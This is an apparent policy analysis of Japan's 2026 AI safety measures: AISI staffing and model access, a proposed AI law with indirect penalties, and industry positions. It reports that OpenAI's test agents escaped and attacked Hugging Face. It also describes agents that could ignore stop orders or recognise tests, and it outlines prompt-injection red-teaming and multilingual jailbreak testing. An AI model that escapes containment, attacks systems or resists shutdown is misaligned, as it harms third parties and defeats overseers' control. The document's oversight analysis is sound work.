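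The cabinet also hoped to gain bargaining power by making Japan indispensable to others. By the LDP's figures, Japan has 28 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, second only to the United States, and 78 per cent of the market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used to make chips. But Japan seems unlikely to threaten to withhold these from its main ally to obtain a cybersecurity tool. Friendly arrangements for early access and joint testing look more useful, and the plan's section on foreign cooperation at least allows for them.

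### How far the response went beyond cyber defence

Nearly all the practical work was cyber defence, but some of it was preparation for catastrophic harm. Katayama worried that an attack could spread through the whole financial system and into public services, and the regulator asked banks to prepare for shutdowns.

The government barely addressed the risk of people using AI to develop weapons. In one line of the plan, the cabinet told the police and two other bodies to respond to AI-assisted crime and terrorism, including terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The only example it gave was a better ability to handle "AI-related cyber incidents", which would do little to stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen. Japan AISI's new task of evaluating models for threats to national security is broad enough to include that danger, but the only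 tests the cabinet described specifically were of cybersecurity performance.

Neither of the plan's two main passages on risk mentions loss of control by name. The cabinet came close when it wrote about autonomous attacks and chains of malfunctions, and it wanted developers to build "control functions" into their systems. But the cyber measures mostly address attacks that "maliciously use AI", a phrase that implies a person means to do harm. On 10 July, Takaichi also spoke of the danger of people misusing high-performance AI in cyberattacks, according to Asia Today.

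The plan came too early in the summer to take account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Takaichi's November statement to the Paris meeting was broader and, unlike the plan, mentioned loss of control.

The work done in the spring still helps against such agents, because a patched system is harder for any attacker to break into. But the government needs a prompt warning from the developer to learn that an agent has escaped from a test, and the measures of May and July set no penalty for a company that gave none.

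## What can Japan's AI Safety Institute find out about a model?

Japan AISI can test how a model answers questions, particularly in Japanese, and it advises companies on testing their own systems. In spring 2026 it could not yet judge for itself whether a frontier model was dangerous. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money. Lack of access is probably just as serious a problem, because American developers and the US government largely decide who may test a new model before its release.

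### A small institute inside another agency

Prime Minister Kishida called for an institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) that it had opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to METI. The Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies help direct the institute's work, and five public research bodies, including the IPA, are its partners.

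The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM Japan for more than twenty years and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, according to slides from Japan AISI (2024). In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed her as chief data officer of the Sompo group, so she appears to do both jobs. The institute may therefore not have a full-time director, though a second job at an insurer is less awkward than one at an AI developer would be.

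The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, compares it with its British counterpart:

| | Japan AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people who also work elsewhere | About 200 or more, 90 of them specialists |
| Staffing target | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 | 300 |
| Funding | 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start, about 20 billion yen |

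The funding gap may be smaller than it looks because the figures cover different things. The government added 8.8 billion yen for fiscal 2025, more than twenty times the previous year's supplement. The money is for test tools, a dedicated test environment, computing power and research on robots that work alongside people.

Hiring has been slower. The cabinet promised in December 2025 to double the staff, but the institute still had 31 people in April. Takaichi had told ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain, but the Cabinet Office's targets are only half that number. In its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the institute blames a general shortage of AI specialists and the limits on public-sector pay. The IPA planned to change its rules to allow higher salaries, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*.

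The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance, and three on AI security and national security. The others would handle administration, foreign liaison and a survey of how people use AI. Secondments can fill posts quickly, but few ministries are likely to have spare staff who know how to test a frontier model.

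### Guides for companies that test their own systems

Most of the institute's published work helps businesses check their own products. The institute defines AI safety as a combination of safety and fairness, privacy, security and transparency that reduces physical, psychological and economic risks to society. This definition is broad enough to cover catastrophes, but its guides are mainly about everyday products.

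The evaluation guide sets out what a business should check, who should check it and when. The first edition, from 2024, had ten criteria, including harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. A company preparing a customer-service chatbot might use them to check whether the chatbot insults people, invents a refund policy or reveals someone else's address. In March 2025 the institute added material on AI that handles images and sound. The latest edition, summarised in Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), came out in July 2026.

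The second guide covers red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. The testers plan their attacks, carry them out, then report the weaknesses and propose fixes. They might hide an instruction in a document and see whether the chatbot follows it when a user asks for a summary. In March 2025 the institute added detailed procedures and sample reports, after trying the method on a prototype.

In September 2025 the institute also released a free testing tool with its own set of questions. NEC and other contractors developed the tool, and companies can adapt it to their own systems. About ten companies joined a task force to improve it. The risks covered in their report (Japan AISI, 2026) include invented facts, bias, data leaks and copyright problems, as well as fraud and cyberattacks committed with AI.

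These tools are useful to a careful company that doesn't know where to start, but much less useful for finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing for that takes biologists who can tell an answer that would work from one that only sounds plausible, and usually a version of the model without its normal refusals. A company that tests itself can also keep the results private.

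METI plans to spend the new money mostly on more of the same kind of work. Its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) sets targets of one guide and one testing tool for advanced systems such as AI agents, plus three datasets and one evaluation program. The benchmarks are to cover bias, false information, leaks, security, agents and attempts to get round a model's refusals. The ministry says the intended result is higher private investment in AI.

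Murakami (2026), in *AISIの活動紹介*, likewise says the institute's goal is the AI-friendly Japan described in the AI Basic Plan. But one of the three roles she lists is preventing AI incidents that endanger lives, property or national security. The institute therefore has a mandate to look for catastrophic risks, even if its early work has focused on other things.

### Joint tests with other countries

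Japan AISI gets some of its practical experience from an international network of similar institutes, which first met in November 2024. In one joint test, the network examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore led the test, and the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, came out in June 2025.

The participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, English, Korean, Farsi and Swahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, for private information or for copyrighted material, and others were tricks to get round the models' refusals. An AI model graded the answers, and people reviewed them too.

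The safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that testers need culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human reviewers. Japan is well placed to do this work, because a developer in California may not notice that its model refuses a request in English but grants it in Japanese.

But both models were open-weight, so anyone, including the institutes, could download and run them without the developers' permission. Neither was among the most capable models of its time. The exercise showed that Japan could contribute to a shared test, but not that it could examine an unreleased frontier model.

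The next exercise, which the network reported in July 2025, tested AI agents. One part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other, led by Britain, covered cybersecurity. The participants were mainly trying to work out how to test agents, so their results are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model was.

### Access to frontier models

Japan AISI's best-known link with a frontier developer is a memorandum of cooperation signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day Dario Amodei visited Takaichi. The two agreed to share information and good practice on evaluation, develop tests for capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not include access to models before release.

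In December 2025 the LDP's digital policy headquarters proposed that developers around the world should commission Japan AISI to evaluate frontier models before launch. Under the Cabinet Office's April plan, the institute would check new products for misuse, starting with those from companies that have signed a memorandum, but only if those companies agree.

In June 2026 Anthropic gave Japan's government and some banks access to Claude Mythos, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Major banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber shortly before. Ministers welcomed the access as a way to strengthen Japan's defences, and did not mention a role for Japan AISI. But a bank that uses Mythos to search its own software for flaws will not necessarily learn whether the model would help a novice attack a power company, or whether it would resist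 being shut down.

An institute with this kind of access can still lose it when the next model comes out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting Britain's institute test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. That would have excluded Japan too. ITPro also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their late-September models from foreign testers until American officials had reviewed them.

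Britain regained at least some access in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

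Britain has several times as many staff as Japan and a longer record of testing unreleased models, so its difficulty getting access to them is a bad sign for Japan. Hiring 200 people would not by itself make an American company hand over a model. The American centre has agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, despite its small staff. The Cabinet Office estimates that the centre has about 30 staff, based on 2024 figures, while Japan AISI estimates about 60.

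Staff still matter, because a developer has little reason to share an unreleased model with an institute that cannot test it properly. Japan AISI may do best by offering the British or American institutes something they lack, such as Japanese-language attacks or tests on industrial robots, in return for a place in their evaluations. Its proposed legal role under a revised AI Promotion Act might also help.

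In November the government also planned to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The developers would still test the models themselves.

### Findings on catastrophic risk

In its annual report of March 2026, the institute lists no finding of its own on whether a named frontier model could carry out a major cyberattack, help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon, or escape human control. The closest work it lists is the cybersecurity part of the joint test on agents. The institute has also published a survey of known attacks, but these are attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with their training data. It may have done more since March, or reported to ministers in private.

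In April the Cabinet Office explained that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and relied on its partners and contractors. It added that the institute had not examined, from a national security standpoint, whether models malfunction deliberately, steer users' opinions or contain backdoors (hidden ways to control or break into them). The joint tests show that it is slightly too harsh to say the institute could not evaluate models, but they do not change the assessment on national security.

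For now Japan uses other countries' findings, as its financial regulator did in May with the British institute's report on Mythos. Using an ally's work makes more sense than having every country repeat the same expensive test. But Japan has to wait for the results, and Britain chooses which questions to study and which findings to share.

The April plan would fill part of the gap. By fiscal 2028, the institute would have its own test environment and evaluate whether AI can help make chemical or biological weapons, a risk the plan lists alongside deepfakes and copyright infringement. It would also collect reports of AI incidents, including foreign ones, and share them with the security ministries.

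The plan does not list a test for loss of control. In such a test, evaluators might give an agent a task in a sealed computer environment, tell it to stop, and watch whether it obeys or tries to get around the order. A reassuring result would be hard to trust, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests. To run the test well, Japan AISI would need close access to the model and experienced researchers, and in April it was short of both.

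Speed is another difficulty. The institute says that its many partner bodies have different rules for handling information, and that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A warning about an escaped agent might need to reach a dozen ministries within hours.

### The evaluation platform from NICT, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet

Another Japanese project may be able to test models sooner, though mostly for other things. Mynavi News reported that NICT, the state communications research institute and a partner of Japan AISI, announced the project on 14 October 2026 with the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet. NICT is building the evaluation system. Sakura Internet aims to start running it in the next fiscal year and is considering trials on Japanese and foreign models.

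The three organisations want to fix a weakness in standard tests. If testers always use the same questions, a developer can train its model on them and get a high score without making the model any safer. NICT's system writes new provocative questions automatically, grades the answers and produces training data to correct the faults it finds.

Two prototypes are already running. WISDOM-CE compares a model's answers with many web pages to find contradictions that may indicate invented facts or bias. WISDOM-AR generates many risky questions, assesses whether the model's answers are abusive or encourage crime or antisocial behaviour, and outputs the reasons for each assessment.

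The system also checks whether answers fit Japanese law and culture. For example, a chatbot is defective if it gives a Japanese tenant advice based on Californian law. The partners worry that foreign models will spread through Japan before anyone has properly tested them there, which is a reasonable concern for a ministry or a bank.

In this project, as in much of Japan AISI's work, "safety" mostly means that a model gives acceptable answers. The same methods could help test for catastrophic misuse if specialists added questions about weapons. But an accurate recipe for a pathogen might pass a check for false statements, so the system would have to recognise it as dangerous. An agent can also give polite, truthful answers while doing something its users never asked for. Testers will only discover this if they watch what the agent does as well as what it says.

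## What would the proposed change to the AI law require?

The government plans to require providers of the most capable AI services to take precautions against cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour, and to tell the government about any serious harm. A company would face a penalty only if it ignored a request for information or a formal order. In early December 2026 the plan was still an outline for a bill, and the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties, remained in force.

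### A month from first meeting to outline

On 26 October 2026 officials told the government's AI expert panel how a new working group would review the Act. The group first met two days later. On 11 November its members heard from six AI companies and discussed a first draft, and on 18 November they considered a fuller version by correspondence. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, Jiji Press reported. The government plans to consult the public before submitting the bill to the Diet's ordinary session of 2027, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

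That is fast, given that the panel behind the 2025 Act spent six months on its report alone. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) lists the new group's seven members, including its chair, Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Three of the others, Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, had already done much of the thinking when they helped write the 2024 draft law on frontier AI, which is partly why the group could move quickly. The remaining three are a computer scientist, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

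日本時事新聞 is a little-known online newspaper, but it quotes the group's papers at length. The contents of the 27 November outline are harder to establish. Infobae gives the most detail, but takes most of it from the website Startup Fortune and from the Japanese and Korean press.

### Why the government changed course

The group's main reason was that the risks had changed. In its 18 November draft, the group wrote that since the start of 2026 people had grown more worried about serious harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, CBRNE threats and AI that behaves unexpectedly, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026).

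"Unexpected behaviour" is a cautious phrase for something close to loss of control. The Korean broadcaster SBS, citing the Mainichi newspaper, reports more bluntly that the government wants to be able to punish a company that refuses to correct a system that has gone out of control or that terrorists are using for cyberattacks. The plan is the first legislative proposal from the Japanese government itself that clearly aims at catastrophic risk, because it names the relevant dangers and puts duties on the providers of the most capable systems.

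The second reason was that, according to the group, "some businesses" had not cooperated with investigations that officials carried out under Article 16 of the Act. The group did not name the businesses or identify the investigations. The 2025 panel had hoped that a legal duty would influence companies even without a penalty. These refusals are good evidence that it was too hopeful, but the group gave no numbers, so it is unclear how common they are.

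Article 16 may also be too narrow. At the first meeting, one member of the group pointed out that the article assumes someone's rights have been infringed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another member thought that some kinds of disclosure might now need binding law.

The third argument, made in the 2024 draft law and again in the LDP's white paper in May, is that in an emergency, a government that can only ask for information gets less of it, and gets it later, than one that can impose penalties. The working group added that California and the European Union already impose duties on AI companies.

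This is the strongest argument for penalties because it applies whatever goes wrong with the AI. But a penalty would not give Japan the power that the US government has over American developers. In Nippon.com's *Япония переходит к активной киберзащите*, the interviewer recalls that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily close worldwide access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Masaaki Taira, the LDP lawmaker who helped lead work on the white paper, replied that a country cut off from oil could last for months on its reserves, while a country cut off from an AI model would lose it at once. Realistically, the most Japan can expect from a penalty is that an American developer's lawyers will include it among the governments they have to contact.

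### Which services the law would cover

At the meeting of 11 November, officials sorted AI by whether a system is above a certain level of capability and whether the danger is one of a few specific risks. They saw a strong need for binding law only where both are true. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

By 18 November, the specific risks covered by the proposal were cyberattacks, CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour, but only where they seriously disrupt society. Problems such as fake videos of politicians and copyright disputes would remain under existing laws.

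The law would cover services that meet two conditions. First, a service's AI must be capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm. Officials are considering using training compute to measure capability, and may exempt services that pose little risk because they do one specialised job. Second, people in Japan must use the service "to a certain extent". Foreign services that meet both conditions would "naturally" fall under the law, the group wrote. In the outline of 27 November, officials refined the second condition to mean enough users in Japan to pose a risk, but still gave no number.

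The outline names no companies. Jiji Press thought officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and Infobae cites the Seoul Economic Daily as adding Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Counting users is an odd way to identify catastrophic risk. A chatbot used by ten million students may be harmless, and one capable person could attack the power grid with a model that hardly anyone in Japan has heard of. The group chose this test for fairness, because a foreign company needs a way to know that Japanese law applies to it. That is reasonable for a law with penalties, but it is an argument for setting the user threshold low.

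Companies that build products on someone else's model would mostly avoid the new requirements. The group thought it made more sense for the original provider to take the precautions, and was wary of imposing the same duties again on companies that use the model. A bank that runs a help desk on ChatGPT, for example, would probably have no new duties.

This works less well for open-weight models. If a small Japanese firm strips the safeguards from such a model and offers a service based on it, the original developer can do nothing. Members raised the related problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify, but the published accounts of the drafts don't show that they solved it.

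### What companies would have to do

The group's draft would require companies to report to the government and to take measures to keep people safe from the risks of AI.

According to Infobae, the first duty would include blocking answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. The Seoul Economic Daily says companies would also have to check the identity or other attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it limited Mythos to selected organisations.

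Ministries would put the technical details in guidelines, which they could update as models change. The Diet may therefore vote on the bill without knowing how strict the duty will be.

The guidelines will matter most for loss of control. Blocking dangerous answers does not help when an agent ignores an instruction to stop. The duty in the November draft is broad enough to cover reliable shutdown mechanisms and close monitoring of agents, but the examples in the press are all about misuse. If the guidelines follow those examples, the law will cover unexpected behaviour without requiring any measures against it.

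Under the second duty, a company would have to tell the government when it detects serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Officials could also request reports. The 2024 draft went further by requiring regular reports, which officials would review and publish.

The bill would also give Japan AISI a larger role, possibly including technical investigations of companies. The institute is short of staff, so officials may get the legal power to demand test results before they have enough people who can interpret them.

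### How the indirect penalty would work

At present, officials who suspect that a model is helping its users attack power companies can only ask the developer about it. The bill would give them these steps:

1. They request a report. If the company refuses, it already risks a penalty.
2. If its safeguards look inadequate, they recommend a correction.
3. If it ignores the recommendation without a good reason, they order the correction.
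4. If it disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

The group called this an "indirect" penalty. It explicitly rejected direct penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, in developing and using AI. A developer with very poor safeguards would therefore break the law but face no penalty, as long as it answered officials' questions and obeyed their orders to fix the problems.

Japan used the same design for restaurants and bars during the pandemic. It has an advantage for AI because nobody can yet define "safe enough" precisely in a statute, but an order can specify exactly what one company must fix. It is then fairly easy to show whether the company has done so.

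The drawback is that every company can fail at least once without penalty. This hardly matters for most products, since officials can correct the fault before many people suffer. But if the first failure is a catastrophe, the order comes too late.

The penalties may also not cover companies that fail to report serious harm unprompted. The draft of 18 November lists penalties for breaching "the reporting duty", which includes unprompted reports. But the group's explanation mentions only companies that ignore a request or a recommendation, and Infobae describes the later outline in similarly narrow terms. If the narrow version becomes law, a company that conceals an incident will not risk a penalty until officials hear about it from someone else and ask. That would be strange, because the main argument for the bill was that Japan learns about incidents too late.

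### What is still undecided

The most widely reported figure, a fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), comes from the business newspaper Nikkei, not from the outline. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) adds a prison term of up to a year and treats inspections of company premises as settled. Infobae contradicts Faisal on inspections and mentions no prison term, so his account deserves little weight until the government publishes a bill.

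| Question | Outline of 27 November | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | No level; training compute is one possible measure | None |
| How many users in Japan? | Enough to pose a risk; no number | None |
| How soon must a company report harm? | Undecided; cites American state laws that allow 15 days or 72 hours | None |
| How large is the fine? | No figure; officials should look to Japan's other digital laws | 100 million yen (Nikkei) |
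| Can officials inspect premises? | Officials should consider whether they need the power | Yes, where safeguards are weak (Nikkei) |

The capability threshold is the hardest of these to settle. The group looked at the thresholds used by the European Union and some American states, which are based on training compute but set at different levels. One member objected that developers will need less and less computing power for the same abilities, so the threshold would also have to depend on what a model can do. That is right in principle, but Japan AISI is not ready to measure it.

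A 15-day reporting deadline is reasonable for a careful account of a data leak. But even 72 hours is far too long if an agent has escaped from its developer and is breaking into other companies' systems. The government could ask for a short warning within hours and a full report later.

A fine of 100 million yen would be trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or Google, but it could still have some effect, because a large company would not want to tell its customers that it had defied a government order, especially if they include Japanese banks and ministries. It would have less effect on a company with no office or reputation in Japan. Members said at the first meeting that if officials could not enforce the law abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies.

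Inspection raises the same difficulty. Officials could visit a developer's sales office in Tokyo, but the model weights and test records are probably in the United States. The outline also proposes limits on any inspection power and protection for trade secrets.

### What the government chose not to regulate

The group wrote that it would be "not appropriate" to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and that Japan had no need to change its policy of promoting AI. It also called a single law for every kind of AI risk "not appropriate". Like the 2025 panel, it preferred to leave AI in each field to that field's own laws, with medical law covering medical AI, for example.

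The case against a single broad AI law is fairly strong. A regulator that already knows medical devices is more likely than a new AI office to spot a bad diagnostic tool, and under a single law, companies would have to satisfy both.

The decision not to regulate development is harder to defend. Members noted at the first meeting that industry laws mostly apply to the use of a product, which leaves no rules for building and testing models. On 11 November officials still planned to work out how to regulate research, development and services separately, but a week later the draft put duties only on companies that provide AI as a service.

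Some of the most worrying incidents happen before a system is offered as a service. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody in Japan was using them, and under the outline the law doesn't cover a system with no expected users in Japan and no other link to the country. If similar agents attacked a Japanese hospital next year, OpenAI might have no duty to tell the Japanese government, even though the law would probably cover its ordinary products. The government could close this gap without regulating research by requiring covered providers to report any serious incident that affects Japan, whichever of their systems caused it.

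### Would the law hold back innovation?

Members of the working group worried that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. They also warned against treating every problem involving AI as a matter for the AI law. Some of the companies the group consulted also asked for narrow duties.

Most of the plan addresses this concern. The duties would apply to a small number of providers, not to ordinary users or most companies that build on other people's models. The group wanted Japanese rules to be compatible with foreign ones, so that global companies could comply without much extra work. It also wanted clear criteria, protection for trade secrets and no duplicate paperwork. The law would not penalize anyone for releasing a product that later turned out to be flawed, so a company acting in good faith would have little reason to worry.

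The objection is stronger on the undecided points. A Japanese developer planning a large model today cannot know whether the law will cover it, and investors dislike uncertainty. Identity checks could also inconvenience security researchers, who need capable hacking tools for legitimate work. These concerns are good reasons to set a high, clear threshold, but not to drop the bill. If the threshold were close to those in foreign laws, few if any Japanese models would meet it.

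### Would it act only after harm?

The opposite complaint is that the state would step in only after the damage was done. Members of the group came close to making this complaint when they asked about reports when harm is only likely, and raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. No outside critic appears to have made it publicly during November.

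The complaint is unfair if applied to the whole plan, which improves on Article 16 in three ways. The duty to take precautions would apply from the start, before anyone was hurt. A company would have to report a concrete risk as well as actual harm, and officials could demand information when serious harm was only a possibility.

The complaint about enforcement is fair, because each step takes time. Officials have to question the company, read its answer, make a recommendation, wait to see whether the company complies and then give an order. That may be quick enough for a chatbot that gives bad advice about chemicals, but a swarm of AI agents can do its damage in a weekend. The published accounts of the drafts include no emergency orders and no power to make a company suspend a service, although an ordinary order might cover suspension.

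The change also would not require anyone in Japan to approve or test a model before its release. Approval for every model would be slow, and developers might respond by launching late in Japan or not at all. An emergency power would be much less burdensome, because officials would rarely use it and companies that behaved well would hardly notice it.

### Deregulation at the same time

One group of advisers was looking for rules to remove while another was drafting penalties. In the June draft of the AI Basic Plan, quoted in the Japan Association of New Economy's comments, the government promised a "fundamental review" of laws, guidelines and working rules across all ministries to help AI spread through society. A new council on AI and digital reform met on 22 October, six days before the working group. Its nine experts asked for clearer rules on contracts made by AI agents, money to help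 local governments adopt AI, and a clear lead body for regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

A panel of twelve experts under that council first met on 24 November, three days before the outline of the penalties came out. It discussed draft principles for ministries to redesign rules on the assumption that people use AI. Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI* reports that officials want to split the work of licensed professions, such as drafting documents and auditing, into separate steps and let AI take over some of them, while humans keep final responsibility. At present, for instance, only a qualified lawyer may represent clients for a fee. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and settle the basic principles by the end of the year, 日本時事新聞 reported.

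Shishido chairs both groups, and Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister responsible for digital policy, spoke at the opening of both. Shiozaki told the working group that debating only whether to regulate more or less was no longer enough. Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues (2026) had made a similar case in June, as members of the government's regulatory reform council, in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*. They wanted to "modernise" rules for AI by loosening some and creating or tightening others where the risk required it.

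The government wants strict rules for a handful of providers and easier rules for the many people and organisations that use AI, which is a sensible division if the strict rules work. But as more tax offices, law firms and town halls rely on agents built on the same few models, one faulty model can do more damage, and the bill would leave the precautions almost entirely to the model's provider. The easier rules may also come first. The reform principles were due by the end of 2026, while the bill will not reach the Diet until 2027 and would take effect some time after that. Opening up the licensed professions will probably also need changes to the law, which may shorten the delay between the two.

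On 10 July the Diet passed a privacy law that eases limits on the use of personal data for AI development and strengthens safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). As the government described the bill in June, developers could use certain data without asking each person's consent, but would pay a surcharge if they broke the conditions. This would directly penalise a company for what it does while developing AI, which the working group ruled out where safety is concerned. Misuse of a database is easier to define than an unsafe model, but the law does show that the government will punish AI developers directly when it thinks the rule is clear enough.

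Civil liability might eventually do some of what the indirect penalty cannot. The panel of 24 November is also studying who should pay when an AI agent causes a loss, and hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. Its examples involve small losses, such as when an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel room. But if developers had to compensate people for harm from badly built systems, they would have a reason to build them carefully even before an official asked. Liability would help least with the largest disasters, where the damage could easily exceed what the company can pay.

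## How have companies in Japan responded?

Japanese business groups and developers have mostly preferred guidelines to laws. The dangers they describe are mostly industrial accidents, false information and cyberattacks. SoftBank's founder wants superintelligence to arrive soon. An American company, Anthropic, made the clearest call for binding rules on frontier AI, and its Japanese arm gave its views at a government hearing on 11 November 2026. The outline that followed met several of the companies' requests, but officials had drafted its core before the hearing.

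### The business federations

Keidanren, which represents Japan's large, established companies, has been represented wherever the government has discussed an AI law. Miho Naganuma, who works at NEC and leads a Keidanren group on international digital strategy, sat on the panel that prepared the 2025 Act (Cabinet Office, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024). She is now a member of the review working group.

Her contribution is hard to trace because officials leave speakers' names out of the minutes. She may have been the industry member who praised the panel's draft report in December 2024 for being considerate towards companies. But the Cabinet Office's attendance list for a meeting that September also includes people from the Software Association of Japan, the Japan Deep Learning Association, Fujitsu and NTT.

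Keidanren is not among the 38 organisations that commented on that draft, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. It had less need to comment because it had a seat on the panel, but NEC and Fujitsu, whose employees were also on the panel, did comment. So did SoftBank, Hitachi, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. About a quarter of the organisations were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

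The Japan Association of New Economy, founded by Hiroshi Mikitani of the online retailer Rakuten, speaks more for internet companies. It wrote to the government at least three times in the first half of 2026. In January it commented on a draft code on copyright and transparency in generative AI. Under the code, a company would follow each principle or explain why it did not. The association asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, and wanted companies to be able to rely on the disclosures they already make to investors.

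In March the association sent officials examples of rules that it believed were holding AI back. The first concerned a system, based on state-commissioned research, that predicts the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia with about 80 per cent accuracy and suggests care that might prevent them. This example illustrates why companies want easier rules for using AI, and is unrelated to frontier models.

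The association's fullest statement is its reply of 23 June to the draft AI Basic Plan. The association wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the basis of policy, because a company may abandon a product if the rules keep changing between planning and sale. It also asked officials not to force companies to disclose trade secrets such as a system's design or training process.

The association also wanted the law to reduce or remove a company's liability if the company had followed the guidelines and its AI still caused harm. It argued that companies would otherwise have no incentive to follow soft law. This argument is awkward for a group that wants to rely on soft law, and it contradicts the 2025 panel's belief that Japanese companies are so careful that new rules might make them too cautious.

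Some legal protection would be reasonable where guidelines are specific. A hospital that has followed a detailed testing procedure has a good case for leniency. But the AI Guidelines for Business let each company decide how to reach general goals, so a company could claim to have complied after doing very little, and the people it harmed would bear the loss.

The only danger from frontier AI that the association described was a cyberattack using a model such as Claude Mythos. It said AI that autonomously finds and exploits unknown software flaws was a realistic threat. As a remedy, it proposed technology that keeps data encrypted or hidden even while a computer is processing it. This would make stolen access less useful to an intruder, but would not stop an AI agent from breaking in or shutting a system down.

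The association asked the government to define how much human supervision AI agents need, including when and how often a person must intervene and how that could work with a system designed to act by itself. These questions bear on the problem of loss of control, but the association raised them mainly to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### SoftBank and superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, founder of the technology investor SoftBank Group, is Japan's best-known promoter of artificial superintelligence. In June 2024 he told shareholders he believed he was born to bring it about. He described it as AI ten thousand times as intelligent as a human and expected it within about ten years.

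Son and many of the people who issued the warnings therefore agree about how powerful AI could become and how soon, but they disagree about whether to hurry. The signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted to ban the development of superintelligence for the time being, while Son has made building it his company's mission.

He has also invested heavily in the idea. In January 2025 SoftBank joined OpenAI and Oracle in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States, with Son as chairman. By the end of that year SoftBank owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI. Any long pause in frontier development would threaten that investment, which gives Son a financial reason to be optimistic. A serious accident would threaten the investment too, so SoftBank also had a financial reason to press OpenAI on safety after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is better placed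 to do so than most Japanese companies.

SoftBank's telecommunications company, SoftBank Corp., is a more conventional participant in Japanese AI policy, and its subsidiary SB Intuitions builds Japanese-language models.

### Other Japanese developers

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that designs AI chips and builds models for industry, argued most directly against early legislation. In its slides for the government's panel, *AIの法制度について* (2024), the company argued that it would be hasty to pass a law straight after issuing the guidelines, which were then five months old, and that officials should first find out how well voluntary efforts worked.

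The company also rejected starting with strict rules and relaxing them once the public felt comfortable, because it believed Japanese companies would already have lost to foreign competitors by then. That is a reasonable fear for a company that sells AI to factories, but it would not apply to a law covering only models well beyond anything the company makes.

The risks Preferred Networks took most seriously came from its own business. If AI running a chemical plant behaves unexpectedly, it can injure or kill people and wreck the plant, but engineers can limit the damage with shut-off valves and other equipment that does not depend on the AI. The company was not discussing AI that works around such controls. Its case for waiting for evidence was also much stronger in 2024 than it is now, because some businesses have refused to cooperate with government investigations.

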